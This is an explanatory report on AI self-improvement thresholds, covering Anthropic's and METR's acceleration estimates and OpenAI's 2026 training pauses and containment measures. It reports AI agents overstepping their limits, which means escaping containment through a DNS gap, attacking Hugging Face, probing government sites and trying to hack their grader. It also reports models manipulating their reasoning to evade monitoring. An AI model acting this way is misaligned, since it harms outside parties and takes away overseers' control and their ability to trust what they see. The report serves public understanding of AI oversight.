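The first version of the policy, from September 2023, instead used a threshold of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly an AI's ability to copy itself onto new computers and keep itself running there. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require its next tier of safeguards. It kept them only as a trigger for further tests and added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work and another for a model that could dramatically speed up the growth of effective computing power. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold again in April and July.

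The July revision addressed a hypothetical case in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress without AI, but AI tools restored it to its old level. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided this should not count, because the flat trend might simply continue instead of speeding up. That is reasonable as long as the shortage lasts. If it ended, AI's contribution would remain, and progress could jump to double the old rate without the threshold having been crossed beforehand. Anthropic writes that it wants to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

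These revisions shifted the emphasis from what a model can do to how fast a company is making progress. Testers can test a model's abilities before anyone else uses it, but they need several successive models to measure a rate of progress, and by then the company's researchers may have been working with those models for months.

### What Anthropic has to do

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this promise in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

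The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At this threshold the company's own plans are to:

- fund ambitious and unconventional research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
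- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the outsiders whom it pays to look for them;
- publish reports on its progress, with review by at least one independent party.

One of these was ready before the threshold came into question. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared the results with what outsiders had found in its biological-weapons filters between April and September. This work is useful against misuse but has little bearing on whether a model should help build the next one. The central records are more relevant because people who cannot read all of Claude's code could at least search them for signs that something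 has gone wrong, though they would depend on AI to do the searching.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer past this threshold should be able to argue strongly that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, and that even its chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. By this stage AI may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so Anthropic wants the developer to consider whether an AI has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already includes Claude's review of part of the assessment. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations, however, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

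Anthropic promises to delay in two circumstances. In the first, it has built a model past the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong case for safety or no longer believed that it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic's safeguards are worse. Neither situation seems likely while several companies are close together and keep their research secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies, but says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

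The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to represent the public interest in its governance. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors impose similar risks anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers get about 30 days to comment and may publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop Anthropic from going ahead.

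The signal is fairly definite, but the response is mostly precautions. Anthropic's policy lets research continue while executives consider what to do, whereas Yudkowsky's counter would have stopped the machine before the programmers began to think about it.

### Counting code and asking staff

Benchmarks reveal a speedup in research only after it has produced better models, so Anthropic looks for earlier signs in how its own employees work. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a few per cent before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

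None of these figures measures progress in AI. The share of code written by AI could rise from 80% to 100% without the research getting any faster. Merged lines measure quantity, and Anthropic says that eight times is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity. The poll at least asked about output in general, and it covered only projects that people would have been working on regardless. That restriction matters because much of the work AI does would not otherwise have been done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting it as four years' work would greatly overstate what the company gained.

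People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the trial is a poor guide to the present effect, but it does show that people can get even the direction wrong. Anthropic cites METR's work on such overestimates and expects the true figure in March was somewhat below four.

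Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the 4x figure as very unlikely on one natural reading. On that reading, the AI would be worth as much to the company as having staff who, without AI, could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but thinks at the usual speed falls well short of this. Some employees may have meant output more loosely, and the poll would not show which ones did.

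METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used in arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answers were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before automating all of it.

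METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. By May, people had been using Opus 4.6 for some time, METR had tested it, and nobody had reported that it could automate a major field of research. The reviewers would probably have disagreed if they had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A company deciding whether to use a new model in its research can't rely on this sort of reassurance, because it comes only after the model has been in use.

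### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's next investigation, which was much more extensive, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

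Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified if a grader can tell whether the answer is right. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives estimates of the rate of progress since October 2025 as multiples of the earlier rate.

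| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the main estimate, because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the method. Brinsa notes that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed move the result between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing has changed, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic passed a doubling long ago.

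The 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Other companies may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, a return to normal could look like an acceleration. This matters because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, not the average one.

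Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend. Newer internal models also lie above the old trend, which makes a lasting change of speed more plausible. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. An outsider who waits for releases is therefore likely to notice an acceleration late and underestimate it.

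METR then looked for the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but other explanations were harder to exclude, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The team judged that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. It guessed that AI's share was 80%, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

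AI progress has sped up before, and automation need not have been the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new method like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research. But the rate of progress need not keep rising afterwards, whereas better automated researchers could go on to build even better ones.

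Outsiders can't examine most of METR's reasons for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of its founders, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

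Anthropic's reason for withholding the details is serious. In Burtsev's model, laboratories raise their combined reproduction number by learning from one another, so a full account of how Anthropic accelerated might speed up other laboratories. But this is a reason to show the evidence only to officials or auditors bound to secrecy, and it doesn't justify showing it to nobody once METR has left. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report.

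Anthropic also redacted evidence on the policy's third condition, which requires that the trend seem likely to bring still more acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. That is arguably the most important finding for anyone deciding whether to let the process continue, but readers have to take it largely on trust because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

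### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Several people who looked at much the same evidence in the autumn of 2026 reached different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
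|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI makes research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 November | First amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
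| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic has already crossed it |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models |

The public and private versions of the August report differed more in emphasis than in substance. The private version put the central estimate just under two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because the difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the measurement error, and a reader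 told only that the figure is below 2 could easily imagine 1.3.

Anthropic's confidence was falling at the same time. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further improvement. This makes them less useful as a warning, since they fail just as the capability they measure becomes dangerous.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also judged it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. The review appeared sixteen weeks after 15 July. If progress were twice as fast as before, those weeks would contain about seven months of progress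 at the old pace.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. Cotra's case rests on METR's finding that progress has been twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the rate has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. On a literal reading, the overall rate would have to reach 2.4 times the old one. If AI caused the whole increase, doubling the old rate would be enough. Both the rate and the 80% are too uncertain for any available measurement to show whether Anthropic had met the threshold in October.

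The policy applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* the doubling, so the company can reach the threshold before any doubling is observed. In its 10 November filing, the company relied on its general pace and on future models, not on measurements of existing ones. The system card from the day before concerned a single model, so the two documents can both be right. Zinner sees a good reason to count expectations, because benchmark trends confirm an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November amendment that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards.

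A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The policy also doesn't limit how far ahead a forecast can extend. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

It is also unclear what the determination triggers. Some duties in the policy, such as outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, apply when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed it only because of models that do not yet exist, the review requirement may not apply until one of those models exists. The promise to delay when in the lead is broader and includes a model that the company will "imminently develop". Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still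 listed the July version as current.

A share prospectus was an odd place to announce the determination. Zinner found nothing about it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors learned of it before the general public did. Anthropic stated that it had made a determination, not just that the threshold might lie ahead, and it deleted an earlier sentence saying that it had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold. This makes it harder to read the statement as merely a lawyer's precaution, although a prospectus has to warn of risks and companies have legal reasons to include any that might materialise.

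Anthropic also admitted in the first amendment, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report, that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control. That change would come closer to a rule for deciding to let an AI begin improving itself than anything in the current policy.

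### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates a factor of about ten. Her argument has three steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Cotra assumes that training compute grows no faster than before. Software progress must then make up the whole difference, and she puts the necessary speed-up at about 2.5 to 3. This agrees with Anthropic's own example, in which a doubling overall required three years' worth of software progress in one. She widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the doubling and AI's share of it are uncertain.
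2. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that speed is proportional to the square root of each. If AI increases only the labour, that labour must rise by the *square* of the speed-up in software, which gives between 4 and 9.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra assumes that the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution must then keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed. After several months of this, she thinks, the uplift may need to be about 10.

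Cotra gives no exact calculation for the last step, but it can be roughly estimated. Research effort has been growing about threefold a year, which has kept software progress roughly steady, so ideas must be getting about three times harder to find each year. At double speed, they would get nine times harder to find in a year. Normal growth in staff and chips covers a factor of three, and AI has to supply the other three. Because only the square root of labour counts, the labour uplift has to grow ninefold a year. An uplift of 4 would reach 10 after five months, which matches Cotra's figure, but 4 is the bottom of her range. If the threshold were 2.5 times normal software progress, the same arithmetic would start at about 6 and reach 25 after five months.

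The answer also depends heavily on the equal weighting in the second step and on the size of the overall speed-up. The table leaves out the third step. It assumes that compute and software used to contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's example, and that the whole speed-up is due to AI.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Uplift if labour has 2/3 of the weight | Uplift if labour has 1/2 | Uplift if labour has 1/3 |
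|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 11 | 25 | 125 |

METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so its data alone can't distinguish an uplift of 3 from one of 20. The steps also depend on the index tracking real capability. If recent models have only become better at the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks, researchers may not have sped up as much.

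Cotra finds support in informal Slack polls of Anthropic employees, who voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and everything known about such estimates suggests that the figure is too high. It is at least consistent with an uplift of about 10 and well above the March median of 4, though the March poll asked different questions and may have reached different people.

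An uplift of 10 in Cotra's sense means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, as if they lived through ten working days for every day outside. This is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. Brinsa recounts that one researcher described a more modest gain to METR. Turning an idea into working code used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, but with AI they test far more ideas.

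Someone who finds the tenfold figure implausible can run the argument backwards. If Redwood Research was right to doubt even a fourfold uplift in the spring, and little has changed since, then either progress has not doubled or AI is not the main reason. The bottom right of the table suggests a similar inference. Nobody at Anthropic claims to be working 125 times as fast, so if experiments matter much more than labour, the overall speed-up from AI can't be anywhere near threefold. The chain is therefore useful even to people who reject its conclusion, because it shows which beliefs about chips, labour and progress are consistent with each other.

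Forecasters should be careful about leaning toward disbelief. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion requires a reproduction number above 1, which a doubled rate does not establish. If the uplift reached 10 and stayed there, progress could slow again as ideas became harder to find. To see whether the acceleration is compounding, Anthropic would have to measure the uplift again with each of its next two models.

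## OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds and its pauses of 2026

As written, OpenAI's rule for self-improvement is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halting further development if a model becomes capable of recursive self-improvement, until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times in response to agents that had broken through their limits. It had not classified any model as having reached its threshold for recursive self-improvement.

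### The High and Critical levels

The framework is a company policy that covers three kinds of dangerous ability. The version of April 2025 made self-improvement a category of its own, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Each category has a High level and a Critical level. For self-improvement they are as follows:

| Level | How OpenAI recognises it | What OpenAI must then do |
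|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Meet its High standard for security |
| Critical, leading indicator | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Critical, lagging indicator | A generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | The same |

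The framework's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. It gives four weeks as a fifth of the time, so the original step took about twenty weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three such generations, or fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, before the lagging indicator was met. The leading indicator should give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't specify a task or score that would show an agent to be superhuman.

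A fivefold speed-up is a far higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. Under Cotra's assumptions for Anthropic, with labour and experiments equally important, reaching it would require software progress nine times as fast as before and an 81-fold labour uplift. Progress could therefore run at three or four times the 2024 pace while the model doing the work was still rated High. The only safeguards the framework lists for High self-improvement are security controls, which make a model harder to steal or tamper with but do not limit how much research it does. For cyberattacks, the High level also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

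OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard, so the halt at Critical was a backstop. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It also kept the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. In that case it would have to say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

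To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI starts with automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads a report on the results, then either judges whether the model has reached the level or asks for deeper tests. It also recommends safeguards. Company leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and need not wait for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but nobody outside OpenAI has a vote.

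The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The first level, like OpenAI's lagging indicator, is based on the pace of progress already observed, while the second depends on what a model can do. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews in that version to cover large-scale internal use of models that reach these levels.

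OpenAI's 2025 levels were in force during both pauses. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, covering released models and some internal uses, to meet Californian and European law, but it kept the first, the Preparedness Framework. In August it announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It first produced guidelines for training runs, which set no new levels for self-improvement, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework that would include those guidelines.

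### The July pause and the Astra restrictions

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

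On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI publicly disclosed the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at that point.

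OpenAI did not say who had ordered the pause. It resumed work in stages, as each type of job met new requirements for isolation from the internet and other systems. For the largest run, it wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, which it hoped to get from smaller ones. OpenAI did not publish a score for either condition.

The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if OpenAI meets these targets, a real breach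 could last an hour.

One restriction that summer did come from a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It noted that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the evidence came from tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, more than three weeks after the company had begun to act.

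The framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified suitable standards. Work on Astra shrank but never stopped, because OpenAI set stricter requirements after it suspected Astra had reached that level but before it confirmed this, and allowed work that met them to continue. According to OpenAI's data, the reinforcement learning compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

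Restricting only Astra made sense if the danger was its skill at hacking, but would do much less against recursive self-improvement. Researchers could switch to a slightly weaker model and keep looking for better algorithms, and whatever they found would improve the successor model.

### The research intern and Pachocki's warning

On 6 September OpenAI published figures on how much of its research was done by AI agents. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

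Running time is a weak measure of research, since an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach counts for as much as one that spends them well. OpenAI also published some evidence about quality, which showed that agents succeeded more often in July than in January. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes at jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, which fits Anthropic's finding that its models lagged behind good researchers in judgement.

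OpenAI concluded that it had met the goal it set the previous autumn of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The system can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

OpenAI did not relate any of this to its own self-improvement levels. An intern is junior to the mid-career engineer described in the High level, although OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, which may make up for some inexperience. The goal for 2028 comes close to the Critical level. If the automated researcher were superhuman, OpenAI would meet its research goal and trigger its promise to halt at the same time. The company acknowledged in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

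Pachocki published his essay the same day. He wrote that he strongly expected the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that he did not think anyone was ready for the consequences. In his view, "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting an AI to act on human values even in situations unlike its training.

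His most specific reason concerned monitoring. OpenAI has checked how its models behave mainly by reading the reasoning they write out. It avoids training them on the content of that reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reported that this monitoring was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

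Pachocki nevertheless directs the research he was warning about. He said OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He thought the strongest argument for speed was the need to defend against other people's AIs, but he did not think it excused recklessness. He wanted company policies such as the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

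The admission about monitoring is hard to dismiss as advertising, because it weakens OpenAI's case that it can control its own systems. But Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged a few days earlier of OpenAI agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed.

### The September pause

On 20 September, two weeks after the essay, an agent escaped containment during a training run. Its task was to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its safety argument for the run had assumed that the agent had no route to the live internet and that monitors would catch it if it found one.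 TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch also failed.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This pause was much broader than the first, which had covered only some reinforcement learning. The company again described the decision as its own without naming who made it. It would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had made further attempts to break out.

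The wider pause seems to have come several days after the escape. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed it within hours of OpenAI's disclosure, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Those incidents added to the pressure on the company, but OpenAI tied the pause to the escape in its own report. It told reporters that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

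Work resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. In late October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new setup in which models train in an offline imitation of the internet, behind several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack these barriers, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks meant to be isolated. Tests like these can show that a strong attacker has not yet found another way out, but they cannot prove that none exists.

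### Safety cases and a 35-second stop

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they start or continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody can fully predict.

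The run that failed on 20 September already had a safety case of some sort, and it was wrong. But because OpenAI had identified the safety case's assumptions, it could see which ones the escape had disproved and had a definite reason to stop other runs that relied on them. A safety case can therefore give a team a signal to stop without measuring how fast AI is progressing. For example, a team that writes down "people understand every change to the training code before it runs" would know to stop when that was no longer true.

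On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a three-stage procedure in which a model must pass a review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments. Before staff can use it, the company tests the model's alignment, and it then monitors the model closely in use. Before customers get access, OpenAI adds protections against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour. The review before staff use matters most for self-improvement, because once staff have the model, it can begin to speed up work on its successor.

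日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two ways of stopping a job. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, a person can order a stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which the company had introduced nine days earlier.

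The 35 seconds are measured from the order to stop and exclude any delay before it. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes, about fifty times as long as the stop itself. The automatic stop avoids that delay because, like Yudkowsky's improvements counter, it doesn't wait for a person to decide. But only a particular forbidden act triggers it, and a model that was rapidly improving its successor might do so entirely through permitted jobs.

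### Stopping before an accident

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will stop valuable work, at least for a while, when its agents do something alarming. An escape is an unusually clear signal because it happens on a particular day and nobody has to estimate what would have happened without AI. OpenAI's executives would learn of a fivefold speed-up from an estimate with a wide margin of error, like METR's figures for Anthropic, and they would have strong commercial reasons to dispute it.

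The Astra restrictions are better evidence that a company can act on a threshold. OpenAI acted on test results, before it was certain and before this model had done any damage. It could apply the same standard to self-improvement by restricting a model's use in research as soon as it could no longer rule out that the model was a superhuman researcher. In mid-2026 it could still have ruled this out fairly easily, because agents did badly on the open-ended projects set by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues. However, hacking is easier to test than research, because a tester can give a model a protected system and see whether it gets in, while good research may take months to recognise.

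It would also be harder to decide when to end a pause prompted by self-improvement. After an escape, engineers can find the gap, close it and test the fix by attacking it. If research is moving faster than people can check it, there is no single gap to close. OpenAI would need better monitoring and alignment, two problems that Pachocki thinks no laboratory has adequately solved, so the pause might last for months or years. Pauses of two weeks or less are little evidence of whether the company would accept one that long, particularly while its rivals kept working.

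OpenAI has since asked for rules that would bind those rivals too. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December, the company wants to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and to require developers to prove at each successive threshold that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass.

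OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when the model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. A company can measure perplexity during training, months before it could see a change in the pace of research. But reinforcement learning can make a model a much better researcher without making it better at predicting text, so a low perplexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dangerous level of self-improvement. OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests.

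## A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next

A threshold for self-improvement works only if somebody can judge whether a model has crossed it, and in the autumn of 2026 well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed one. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposed a law that would largely avoid this argument. A developer that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next one, whether or not anyone thought a takeoff was near.

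### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei had first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. He warned that, if left unchecked, AI progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

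He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

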